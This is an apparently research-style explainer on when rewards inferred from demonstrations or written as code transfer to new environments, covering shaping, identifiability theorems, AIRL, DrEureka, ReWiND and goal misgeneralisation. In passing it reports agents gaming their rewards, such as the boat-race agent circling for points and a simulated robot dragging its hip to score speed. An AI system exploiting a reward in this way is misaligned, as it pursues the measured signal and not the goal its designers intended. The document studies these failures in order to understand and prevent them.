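Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and two actions, "go" and "stay". In A, "go" leads to B and "stay" keeps the agent in A. Once in B, the agent remains there whatever it does and earns 1 per step. The discount factor is 0.9, so being in B is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent in A should choose "go" immediately, which gives a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

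Now add potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged, with a potential of 10 in B and 0 in A.

| Step | True reward | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go" in A | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| "Stay" in A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Either action in B | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |

The shaped reward is 9 for "go" in A and 0 everywhere else. The agent now receives the whole value of B on the step that leads there, and the best policy is still to go at once.

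In a new environment, the two actions swap effects: "go" now keeps the agent in A, and "stay" takes it to B. If the reward still gives 9 for "go" in A, the agent repeats "go" forever, collects 9 per step and never reaches B. Its return is 90 under the shaped reward but 0 under the true reward. The best policy's true return is 9, so the loss $\varepsilon$ is 9.

The same shaping still works after the swap if the reward depends on the state the agent reaches rather than the action it took. Written as a function of the state and the next state, the shaping reward is 9 for any step from A to B and 0 for any step from A to A.

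| Action in A after the swap | Next state | Reward tied to the action | Reward tied to the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go" | A | 9 | 0 |
| "Stay" | B | 0 | 9 |

With the reward in the last column, the agent presses "stay" and reaches B. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds in general. The potentials cancel along each trajectory separately, so the trajectory's probability under the dynamics doesn't matter. The discount factor must stay the same, because shaping terms written for one discount factor don't cancel under another.

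### What demonstrations can determine

In the original world, the true reward and the reward of 9 for "go" lead to identical behaviour, so an algorithm that infers a reward from that behaviour can return either. The standard results about this ambiguity assume an *entropy-regularised* expert, one who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Such an expert sometimes takes every action, and the frequency of each action shows how much better or worse it is than the others.

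Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a formula by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that gives every reward consistent with one such expert. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the expert's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\lambda$ the weight of the randomness bonus and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability of moving to $s'$, then

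$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $v(s)$ can be any number. Choosing different numbers adds potential-based shaping, so one expert identifies the reward up to shaping, with one free number per state. The world with A and B has two free numbers. One combination of them adds the same constant to every reward, which is harmless in a task that never ends. The other determines whether the reward is for being in B or for pressing "go".

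One way to remove this freedom is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. The reward of 9 for "go" and 0 for "stay" is then ruled out, because it differs between two actions in the same state. More generally, a potential $\Phi$ stays hidden only if, in every state $s$, any two actions $a$ and $b$ lead to the same expected potential at the next step:

$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,b)\,\Phi(s')$$

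The reward is identified up to a constant if only constant potentials have this property. The two-state world meets this condition, since "go" and "stay" lead to different states from A. But the true reward must depend only on the state. If the expert also cares about effort, which depends on the action, the method can't find the true reward because it only considers state-only rewards.

The other way is to watch experts with the same goal under different dynamics. This can also be one person who adapts as the environment changes. Rolland and colleagues prove that two environments with dynamics $T^1$ and $T^2$ and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

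$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$$

Here $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ are the tables of transition probabilities for action $a$, $I$ is the identity matrix, $k$ the number of actions and $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states. The left half of the matrix generates everything that shaping can add in the first environment, and the right half does the same for the second. The condition requires that the two have only constants in common. For the original world and the one with swapped actions, the matrix is

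$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 1 & -0.9 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second and fourth rows are equal, and the other two are independent of them and of each other, so the rank is 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1. Demonstrations from both worlds would therefore be enough to show what the expert wants. An expert who switches from "go" to "stay" after the swap evidently wants to be in B.

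Sometimes no number of experts is enough to identify a reward fully. Suppose the lights in a warehouse run on a timer that a robot can't influence. Adding 5 to the reward for every step with the lights on wouldn't change the robot's behaviour, so nobody could detect the addition by watching robots in any number of such warehouses. Rolland and colleagues prove that such a variable, which they call *exogenous*, always prevents full identification. The ambiguity is harmless in any warehouse where the lights run on a timer, but it would matter in one where the robot can reach the switch.

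They therefore also give an exact condition for transfer to one particular new environment. Every reward that fits the first two experts leads to the best policy in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. This condition can hold even when the reward remains ambiguous.

| Demonstrations | Further condition | What remains undetermined |
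|---|---|---|
| One environment | None | One number per state |
| One environment, state-only reward | Only constant potentials look the same to every action | A constant |
| Two environments | The rank condition | A constant |
| Any number, with an exogenous variable | None | At least a part that depends on that variable |

All four rows assume that the algorithm knows the experts' policies perfectly and that the reward doesn't depend on the next state.

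### When the reward can depend on the next state

A reward that depends on the next state protected the agent from the swap, but inferring such a reward is more ambiguous. The expert's behaviour reveals at most the average reward of each action, not the reward for each of its possible outcomes.

A lemma by Skalse and Abate shows how much freedom this leaves. Let $R$ be the true reward. Write $\bar R_{\text{old}}(s,a)$ for the average reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ under the training dynamics, and $\bar R_{\text{new}}(s,a)$ for the average under the new dynamics. Choose any target value $x(s,a)$ for each state and action. Then there is another reward $R'$ with

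$$\bar R'_{\text{old}}(s,a) = \bar R_{\text{old}}(s,a) \quad \text{for every state and action}$$

$$\bar R'_{\text{new}}(s,a) = x(s,a) \quad \text{wherever the two dynamics differ}$$

The first line makes the two rewards indistinguishable in training. The second allows $R'$ to have any average value in the new environment at any state and action where the dynamics differ. The proof solves two linear equations for each such state and action. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

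The rewards for an action's possible outcomes can average to zero in training but not in the new environment, as with the rewards of +100 and −100 described earlier. If success earns 500 and failure earns −500, even a small rise in the chance of success, from 50% to 51%, raises the average reward from 0 to 10.

Skalse and Abate also describe a grid whose floor is slippery during training. An agent that moves right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right and −1 for any of the three to the left. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal square on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, moving right is worth 1 on average under both rewards, moving left −1, and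 moving up or down 0. On a dry floor, the agent always lands where it aims, so the best move is right under the first reward and left under the second.

The swapped actions are another example of this. In training, "go" in A always leads to B, so the demonstrations don't show what reward the agent should get for pressing "go" and staying in A. The reward tied to the action assigns 9 to this case, and the reward tied to the next state assigns 0.

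Skalse and Abate use the lemma to show that the inferred reward may rank policies in nearly the opposite order from the true reward, however similar the two environments are. This is a worst-case result, and it requires large rewards when the environments are similar. If no reward could exceed 1 in size, the change from 50% to 51% could shift an action's average reward by at most 0.02.

### Two experts who are too much alike

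The rank condition has a yes-or-no answer, but nobody observes an expert's policy perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show with a two-state example that meeting the condition is then not enough. With the states called A and B as before, the true reward is 1 in B, and the agent is equally likely to start in either state. Two experts act under these dynamics:

- For the first expert, the next state is A with probability 75%, whatever the expert does.
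- For the second, the next state is A with probability 25%, plus a small amount $\beta$ if the expert chooses "stay" in A.

Now suppose an algorithm recovers a reward with the wrong sign, −1 in B. The first expert's actions have no effect, so that expert chooses at random under either reward, and the wrong reward fits its behavior perfectly. If $\beta$ is small, the second expert's actions have almost no effect, so the wrong reward fits that expert's behavior almost perfectly. Yet the rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero. With perfect knowledge of the second expert's policy, the tiny bias in its choices would reveal the right sign, but in a limited sample of demonstrations that bias can be too small to distinguish from noise.

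The new environment is one where actions matter. If it is the original world, where "go" leads from A to B for good, an agent trained on the wrong reward chooses "go" in A about 4% of the time, compared with 79% for one trained on the true reward. The loss is about 4.81, out of a best possible return of about 16.2. Both numbers are total discounted returns and include the bonus for randomness. On the scale that the paper uses in its definitions, which multiplies returns by 1 − $\gamma$, the loss is 0.48. (The paper's formula for the new dynamics seems to contain a misprint. As printed it gives a loss of about 1.14, while the world described here gives the published 4.81.)

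Restricting the reward to states would not have helped, since both the true reward and the wrong one depend only on the state.

### Principal angles

Identifying the reward depends on whether shaping can disguise different rewards in each expert's environment. The two environments are nearly the same in this respect, even though the chance of A is 75% in one and about 25% in the other. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this similarity with *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions.

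Let $U_P$ be the set of all reward changes that shaping can make under dynamics $P$. To find the first principal angle between two such sets, take one vector of length 1 from each and make the angle between them as small as possible. For the second, do the same using only vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on:

$$\cos \theta_i = \max_{v \in U_P,\; w \in U_{P'}} \langle v, w \rangle$$

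The first angle is always zero because both sets contain the constant rewards. The second is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and its size measures by how much the condition holds. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the second angle between the two experts' dynamics is about 4 degrees. It is about 82 degrees between the original world and the one with swapped actions.

The rewards that fit one expert are like a strip of paper whose width represents the uncertainty from limited data. If the strips for two experts cross at a right angle, they overlap in a small square. If they are nearly parallel, the overlap is long, and rewards at its two ends can be very different even though they fit both experts.

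The first guarantee turns this picture into a bound. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the recovered reward, then it transfers to *any* dynamics on the same states and actions, with a loss of at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\, \sigma \sin^2(\theta_2 / 2)}$$

Here $\theta_2$ is the second principal angle, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the bonus for randomness, the size of the possible rewards and the discount factor. The result also requires every policy to visit every state with some minimum frequency. Other things being equal, the bound for the pair at 4 degrees is almost 400 times the bound for the pair at 82 degrees.

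The second guarantee covers one expert and a new environment close to the expert's own. The loss is then at most

$$\varepsilon_P = \frac{2}{\eta} \max\left\{ \frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2 \sin^2 \theta_{\max} \right\}$$

where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two rewards under consideration. So two sets of demonstrations are most useful when they come from very different environments, while a single set is safest to reuse in a similar one. How quickly small changes in the dynamics add up depends on the discount factor. At 0.9, in a world with as many states as actions, the sine of the largest angle can be up to nine times the size of the change.

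This second guarantee is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that no similarity between environments is enough, because the lemma needs rewards that depend on the next state, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only rewards of limited size that don't. Their guarantee also gets weaker as $D$ grows.

In practice, these bounds guarantee a small loss only if the recovered reward fits the experts far more closely than any realistic number of demonstrations allows. For the usual entropy bonus with a weight of 1, rewards of at most 1, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, two factors in the first bound alone multiply to about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the bounds are worst-case sufficient conditions and may be improvable. The angle is more useful for comparing environments than for predicting an actual loss.

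### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

If some pairs of environments are much more informative than others, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. Researchers can often change an object's weight or friction easily, while every demonstration takes a skilled person's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) gives a method for a fixed list of available environments. The method first collects demonstrations in each environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is roughly right. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose best policy depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, collects demonstrations there, and updates the estimate.

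If the reward depends only on the state, the method would not choose an environment like the first expert's in this second phase. Actions don't affect the state there, so the expert behaves the same way whatever the reward is. If the reward also depends on the action, that environment is informative, because the expert chooses actions with higher rewards more often.

After $n$ rounds, the worst loss across the listed environments is at most proportional to about $1/n$. Once the first phase is over, this rate doesn't depend on the number of listed environments. The same rate holds for environments not on the list, except for an error that more demonstrations can't remove because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

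The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the randomness of the expert's behaviour is known. Getting the randomness wrong adds an error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed model.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) deals with a later step, using the demonstrations to find a policy for a new environment whose dynamics, discount factor and level of randomness may all differ. Estimating the reward first and then treating it as exact passes any errors in the estimate directly into the second step. The paper's method instead solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels the direct effect of small errors in solving the first environment's equations. Errors from limited data on the first environment's dynamics remain.

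To choose one reward among all those that differ by shaping, their method fixes in advance the average reward of some reference policy in each state. A simple version sets the reward of a default action to 0 in every state. In the world with A and B, suppose the default action is "stay". The true reward for staying in B is 1, so B needs a potential of 10 to bring that reward down to 0. This produces the reward of 9 for "go" that fails after the swap. The better estimation method would only find this wrong reward more accurately. Someone has to know the true reward of the default action in each state, and they can't check it using demonstrations from one environment.

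### What this means for reward code

These theorems apply to rewards that an algorithm infers from behaviour, where many rewards can fit the same demonstrations. Someone who writes a reward program, or has a language model write it, can state the goal directly. If the program states the true goal and adds only shaping based on the state and the next state, its optimal policy is also optimal for that goal under any dynamics, with no need to check a rank condition.

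But the swapped actions suggest a way for reward code to fail. The following two programs give the same reward on every step in the original world:

```
# tied to the action
return 9 if state == A and action == "go" else 0

# tied to the outcome
return (state == B) + 0.9 × potential(next_state) − potential(state)
```

A search such as Eureka's would find no difference between the two programs, because agents trained on them with the same seed would be identical. Like an algorithm that infers a reward from behaviour, the search has evidence from only one environment.

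A designer who can read the reward code can test it without training an agent. One test is to keep the state and next state fixed, change the action, and see whether the reward changes. If it does, there should be a reason, such as a penalty for effort. Even then, a penalty on a motor's measured force is likely to carry over better than one on the command sent to it, because the same command can produce a different force on another robot. Another test is to give the code transitions that can't occur in the current environment, such as pressing "go" and remaining in A. Shaping code should read the discount factor from the training settings instead of using a fixed 0.9.

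A reward other than the true goal plus shaping has no such protection, even if it depends only on outcomes. In the boat race, the agent earned points for hitting targets, however it moved the controls. On a course without a lagoon to circle in, an agent trained on the same points might well have finished the race, but its success would have depended on the course as much as on the reward.

### New objects and states

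All the guarantees assume that the new environment has the same states and actions as the old one. They don't apply to new states, such as those created by a new kind of shelf in a warehouse or a glass on a kitchen table. The closest result concerns states that existed but the expert never entered. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identification result for one expert to continuous states and actions, and shows that the reward is determined only up to shaping and arbitrary changes in regions the expert visits with probability zero.

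Describing a reward by features can help it carry over to a new environment. If the features are distance to the target and time spent on a wet floor, the inferred reward can be calculated for any new layout of targets and puddles. Rolland and colleagues show that using fewer features makes the reward easier to identify. But the weight on a feature that never varied during the demonstrations is still a guess, and anything the features don't describe gets no weight. Inverse reward design handles this uncertainty by making the agent avoid whatever the training environment didn't contain.

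Reward code returns a number for a new state unless it crashes. If the number comes from a potential, even a bad value can mislead the agent during training but can't change which policies are optimal.

The rest of the reward has no such safeguard. A program that gives 1 when the cup reaches the table does so even if the robot knocked over a glass on the way. If there was no glass in the original environment, no demonstration, search or test there could have shown that the program needed another line to account for one.

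## Measured transfer to new environments

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states the usual expectation that a reward is easier to reuse than a policy and only needs to be extended to cover new states. Few experiments test this directly, and their number is easy to overestimate because papers use "transfer" for four different results.

| Result | What stays the same | What is new |
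|---|---|---|
| Reward transfer | The reward function | The environment, and a policy trained there |
| Scoring a new task | The reward model | The instruction it scores against |
| Policy transfer | The policy | The environment, often a real robot instead of a simulator |
| Method reuse | The procedure for producing rewards | The task, and a reward written for it |

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) lists Eureka's success with many robot bodies as a benefit for transfer. This success shows reuse of the method rather than transfer of a reward, since GPT-4 wrote a new reward for every task.

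### How adversarial inverse reinforcement learning separates reward from shaping

The founding test of reward transfer with neural networks comes from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, AIRL, trains two networks against each other. A discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the agent:

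$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's current probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $f$ is a function the discriminator learns. The agent's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. When the agent behaves identically to the expert, the discriminator cannot distinguish them, so $D$ is one half everywhere and $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

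So $f$ is a poor reward to reuse if it can be any function of state and action. Suppose the expert in the two-state world of the previous section presses "go" in state A 90% of the time. Then $f$ is log 0.9 = −0.11 for "go" and log 0.1 = −2.30 for "stay". An agent that maximises this reward plus the usual bonus for randomness presses "go" 90% of the time under any dynamics, even if "go" no longer leads anywhere.

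Fu and his co-authors avoid this by splitting $f$ into two learned parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms with $h$ have the form of potential-based shaping, so they can carry the information the discriminator needs about how good it is to reach a state. After training, the designer keeps only $g$. If the dynamics are deterministic and varied enough and the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ is the true reward plus a constant. In the two-state world, $g$ would be higher in B than in A, whichever button leads to B.

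The paper also states that a reward can be right under all dynamics only if it depends solely on the current state. This is too strong, since the true reward plus shaping based on the next state is also right under all dynamics.

### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and an agent trained on that reward performed optimally after they replaced the dynamics. When the reward term $g$ could also depend on the action, the agent did only slightly better than one acting at random.

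In a larger test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. The way around a wall was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right in the new maze. AIRL with a state-only reward was the only method that reached the goal consistently. The rewards that could depend on the action favoured the old path, which was now blocked.

The last test changed the robot itself. The demonstrations came from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran sideways. The experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it had to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs. The table gives averages over five runs.

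| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward, new training | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from AIRL, new training | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from GAN-GCL, new training | −43.4 |
| State-action reward from GAN-GCL, new training | −44.8 |
| Old policy from GAIL, no new training | −58.8 |

The damaged ant crawled forward only when trained on the true reward or on AIRL's state-only reward. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories, is a weak comparison because it also did badly on the undamaged ant. GAIL is a more informative comparison because it imitated the expert almost perfectly on the original body, but its policy was useless on the new one.

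The reward from AIRL transferred only partly, leading to 41% of the score achieved with the true reward. Restricting the reward to states can also lower the score when the environment stays the same. On the running robot Half-Cheetah, the state-only version of AIRL scored 891.9 and the state-action version 1,839.8, perhaps because a state-only reward can't include a penalty for effort.

### Later tests of AIRL

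*oIRL* (2020), a paper on a variant of AIRL that divides the policy into reusable sub-policies, tested old policies on new ant bodies without further training. With one leg shortened, AIRL scored 134.3 and the true reward 335.4. With all legs twice as long, AIRL scored −11.6 and the true reward 142.9. These scores measure policy transfer, so they do not replicate the earlier ant result, and the −11.6 is weak evidence about whether the inferred reward could have trained the long-legged ant.

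*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether AIRL yields a transferable reward with different learning algorithms and in different environments. It gets better results from a hybrid of PPO-trained AIRL and a second algorithm, SAC. The results therefore depend partly on the learning algorithm, as they do with hand-written rewards. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still requires the true reward to depend only on the state.

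A learned reward can be fragile even when it isn't inferred from behaviour. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward directly, using steps from an expert's attempts. The networks often matched the true reward on those steps but computed it in a way that would fail elsewhere. In one case, adding a second goal block distorted the network's outputs, yet an agent trained on them still behaved well. A wrong reward can therefore pass a transfer test by luck, which is a reason to test several kinds of change to the environment.

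### DrEureka and the real robot

Rewards written by language models have mostly faced a different test, which is whether a policy trained in simulation works on a real robot. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, extended Eureka for this purpose. They also automated *domain randomisation*, a technique in which the agent trains in many versions of the simulator with different friction, mass and other physical properties, so that its policy can cope with a real world that matches none of them exactly. The aim is to find a reward $R$ and a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of dynamics that maximise

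$$F_{M^*}\big(\mathcal{A}(M, \mathcal{T}, R)\big)$$

where $M$ is the simulator, $\mathcal{A}$ the learning algorithm and $F_{M^*}$ the success measure in the real world.

The main task was for a small four-legged robot to walk forward at 2 metres per second. DrEureka has three stages:

1. GPT-4 searches for a reward as in Eureka, but the prompt also asks for safe behaviour: a steady torso 0.34 metres above the ground, smooth leg movements, and joints that stay within their limits.
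2. A program tests the resulting policy with one physical property changed at a time and records the lowest and highest values at which it still works.
3. GPT-4 chooses which properties to vary and picks ranges within those limits. For friction, it narrowed the range from 0–10 to 0.5–5.

GPT-4's final reward for walking multiplies five terms:

$$R = e^{-|v-2|} \cdot e^{-5|z-0.34|} \cdot e^{-5u} \cdot c \cdot e^{-0.1\,\Delta}$$

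$v$ is forward speed, $z$ the height of the torso, $u$ its deviation from level, and $\Delta$ the change in the commands to the joints since the last step. The factor $c$ is 0 if any joint exceeds its limits and 1 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, the robot can't make up for a bad posture with speed. A robot moving at exactly 2 metres per second with its torso 20 centimetres too low earns at most 37% of the full reward.

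Without the safety text, GPT-4 wrote a reward for speed with penalties for jerky commands and rotation. This reward produced a faster robot in simulation, at 1.83 metres per second compared with 1.70 for the reward written with the safety text, so a search based only on simulated speed would have selected it. But the simulated robot had learned to drag three feet and its hip along the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

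### How much of DrEureka's result is due to the reward?

Ma and colleagues tested several combinations of reward and simulation ranges on a five-metre track.

| Reward | Simulation ranges | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 |
| GPT-4, no safety text | None | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, with safety text | None | 1.21 |
| GPT-4, with safety text | Human | 1.35 |
| GPT-4, with safety text | GPT-4, average of 16 choices | 1.66 |
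| GPT-4, with safety text | GPT-4, best of 16 choices | 1.83 |

With the human-chosen ranges, the policy trained on GPT-4's reward was only 0.03 metres per second faster than the one trained on the human reward, far less than the variation between trials. Most of the advantage over the human design appeared when GPT-4 also chose the ranges. Adding the safety text raised the speed from 0 to 1.21 metres per second.

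The split is not exact, since nobody tested the human reward with GPT-4's ranges. Those ranges also depend on the reward, because the second stage of DrEureka sets limits for them using a policy trained with that reward. The human reward came with a training schedule that gradually raised the target speed, and policies trained with the reward but without the schedule made little progress in simulation. GPT-4's reward didn't need one, but the real-world speeds don't reflect this advantage.

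The average of 1.66 is a better guide to what a user can expect than the best result. Ma and colleagues found the best of the 16 choices by testing all of them on the real robot, and they had no way to pick it in simulation. The gap between the average and the best was larger when a robot hand had to rotate a cube for 20 seconds. The hand turned the cube by 3.24 radians with the human design, and by 4.67 on average and 9.39 at best with GPT-4's designs. It never dropped the cube with the human design, but held it for an average of 16.3 seconds with GPT-4's.

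A further experiment tested whether the method could be reused for a task with no earlier design to copy, in which the four-legged robot had to balance on a yoga ball. The simulator could only model the ball as rigid. On a real ball, the robot stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory and, with limits on its speed, for more than four minutes outdoors. People still contributed knowledge through the prompt, which included a warning that motor torques are large numbers and a suggested weight of about 0.00001 for any term that used them.

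The real robot never trained on GPT-4's reward, so these results are not evidence that the reward transfers to the real world. DrEureka does include a mild test of transfer to different physics. GPT-4 wrote the reward for the simulator's default physics, and the same code then trained new policies under randomised physics. Those policies worked, but DrEureka did not compare them with policies trained on a reward designed for the randomised physics.

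### New tasks for ReWiND and ARM-FM

A reward model that takes an instruction as input can score tasks it has never seen demonstrated. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained such a model to predict progress from video, using a large public collection of robot recordings and five demonstrations for each of 20 simulated robot-arm tasks. To imitate failures, they used partly reversed videos, as Robometer later did. For example, cutting a 100-frame video at frame 60 and adding the previous 20 frames in reverse makes the correct progress rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.4.

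The new tasks looked similar to the old ones but needed different movements, such as closing a door instead of opening it. A policy that had practised the old tasks trained further on eight new ones, receiving the reward model's score at each step and a bonus for success. It reached a 79% success rate, about twice the rate achieved with the best alternative reward model. With the success bonus alone, the rate stayed near zero. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%, though two of them were from the demonstrations.

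Zhang and colleagues also trained the reward model without any demonstrations from the robot's own environment. In successful videos of new tasks, its scores rose over time almost as reliably as with them (a correlation of 0.77 instead of 0.79). But its ability to rank failures, near-successes and successes fell from 0.82 to 0.18. The model had learned to score new tasks in a familiar scene, and testing it only on successful videos would not have revealed how much it depended on that scene. A person also had to report each success, because the range of the model's scores varied too much between new tasks for a fixed threshold to detect it.

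Zhang and colleagues chose the eight simulated tasks because the starting policy already behaved reasonably on them, which also made the tests easier. They found that the reward did not help a policy that confidently did the wrong task.

ARM-FM, the system that writes reward machines, handles a new task by having a language model write a new reward machine and giving the existing policy the machine's description of each stage as input. Creus Castanver and colleagues trained one policy on two grid-world tasks and then gave it a third that combined familiar steps, such as picking up a blue key and standing to the right of a blue pyramid. The policy solved the third task without further training. This shows that the method can be reused and the policy can transfer, though only on one combined task. They did not train an agent in a new setting with an old reward.

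The method needed no human correction on the key-and-door task or in the Minecraft-like world, but it did on other tasks. In one, the language model did not allow for the agent dropping the key, and in another it gave too few intermediate rewards. On the robot-arm tasks, the agents learned to grasp an object without moving it, so a person rescaled the rewards. Nobody edited the 1,000 machines for a further set of grid worlds, but only another language model checked them.

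### Few tests of frozen reward code

Since 2025, few published studies have taken a reward program written by a language model and used it unchanged to train a new agent after changing the dynamics, the robot's body or the objects. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, a review from August 2026, lists transferable reward knowledge as a direction for future research. Such studies may be scarce partly because a language model can write a new reward so easily that researchers rarely try to reuse an old one. But each new reward also has to be tested for ways an agent could exploit it, and reusing a reward might avoid some of that testing.

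The closest recent experiment is in *FORM* (2025), which uses a learned reward machine. An agent must visit all yellow checkpoints before going to a final location. *FORM* increases the number of checkpoints from two to four and then to six. The reward machine needed no change because its rule refers to "all" checkpoints rather than particular ones. A single policy for the whole task failed in the new environment, but a version with separate policies for different stages succeeded after retraining only the policies that needed it.

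| Study | What changed | Reward in the new setting | Policy in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Wall position, legs | Same | Newly trained |
| *oIRL* | Legs, maze layout | Not used | Same |
| Ma and colleagues (DrEureka) | Simulator to real robot | Not used | Same |
| Zhang and colleagues (ReWiND) | Task | Same model, new instruction | Trained further |
| Creus Castanver and colleagues | Task | Newly written | Same |
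| *FORM* | Number of checkpoints | Same | Partly retrained |

### When the reward is right but the policy is wrong

An agent that behaves badly in a new environment may have been trained with a good reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents still dodged obstacles and enemies skilfully but usually ran past it to the end of the level.

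They call this *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its reward describes. To distinguish it from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's trajectories $\tau$. One is a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and the other is a mixture of arbitrary policies. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent's reward is low and, on average,

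$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{arbitrary}}(\tau)$$

Two conditions are necessary: the training environments must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some other goal must coincide with the intended one during training but not afterwards. In CoinRun, "go right" works in every training level and is probably easier to learn than "find the coin".

Cues other than position can also mislead an agent. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although collecting the extra keys only delayed its reward.

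Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. They did not change the reward, which shows that it was not the cause. A maze with cheese in the top right corner needed much more variety. The agent kept relying on the cheese's location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region around the corner.

Randomising the environment does not always prevent goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports it in grid worlds under ordinary domain randomisation, which maximises the average return. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.1% of its average return. Its *regret* on that level, the gap between its return and the best possible one, is still the full 10 points. Training methods that look for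 environments with high regret were more robust in the experiments, though not in every case.

Retraining in the new environment can show whether a failure comes from a misgeneralising policy or a faulty reward. Suppose one designer gives 10 points for getting the coin and another gives 10 for reaching the right-hand end. In the original levels, both rewards produce an agent that runs right and gets the coin, but misses it when it is placed elsewhere. After retraining with random coin positions, an agent with the first reward should learn to find the coin, while an agent with the second will still run past it and collect its full reward.

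An algorithm that infers the reward from demonstrations in these levels faces the same ambiguity. If it infers "go right", retraining on that reward won't help.

### A protocol for testing reward transfer

A transfer test starts by freezing the reward. For a reward written as code, this means fixing the program, its weights and the discount factor. For a visual reward, it also means fixing the model, the instruction and the camera positions. The tester then changes one factor, such as the friction of the floor, the length of the robot's arm, the layout of the room or the objects in it. If two factors changed at once, either could have caused a failure. The change should be large enough to make the old policy clearly worse, as moving the wall did in the maze.

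Four policies are needed for the comparison:

| Policy | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Old policy, run in the new environment without training | Whether the change requires new behaviour |
| New policy, trained on the frozen reward in the original environment | Whether the reward can train a new agent at all |
| New policy, trained on the frozen reward in the new environment | Reward transfer |
| New policy, trained on a reward designed for the new environment | What redesigning the reward would gain |

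*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* calls for more tests that use a learned reward to train a second policy from scratch, a step that is easy to overlook. It found that failures in such retraining depend on the reward model's design and the data it learned from. If a reward fails this test in the environment where it was learned, the failure is not due to transfer.

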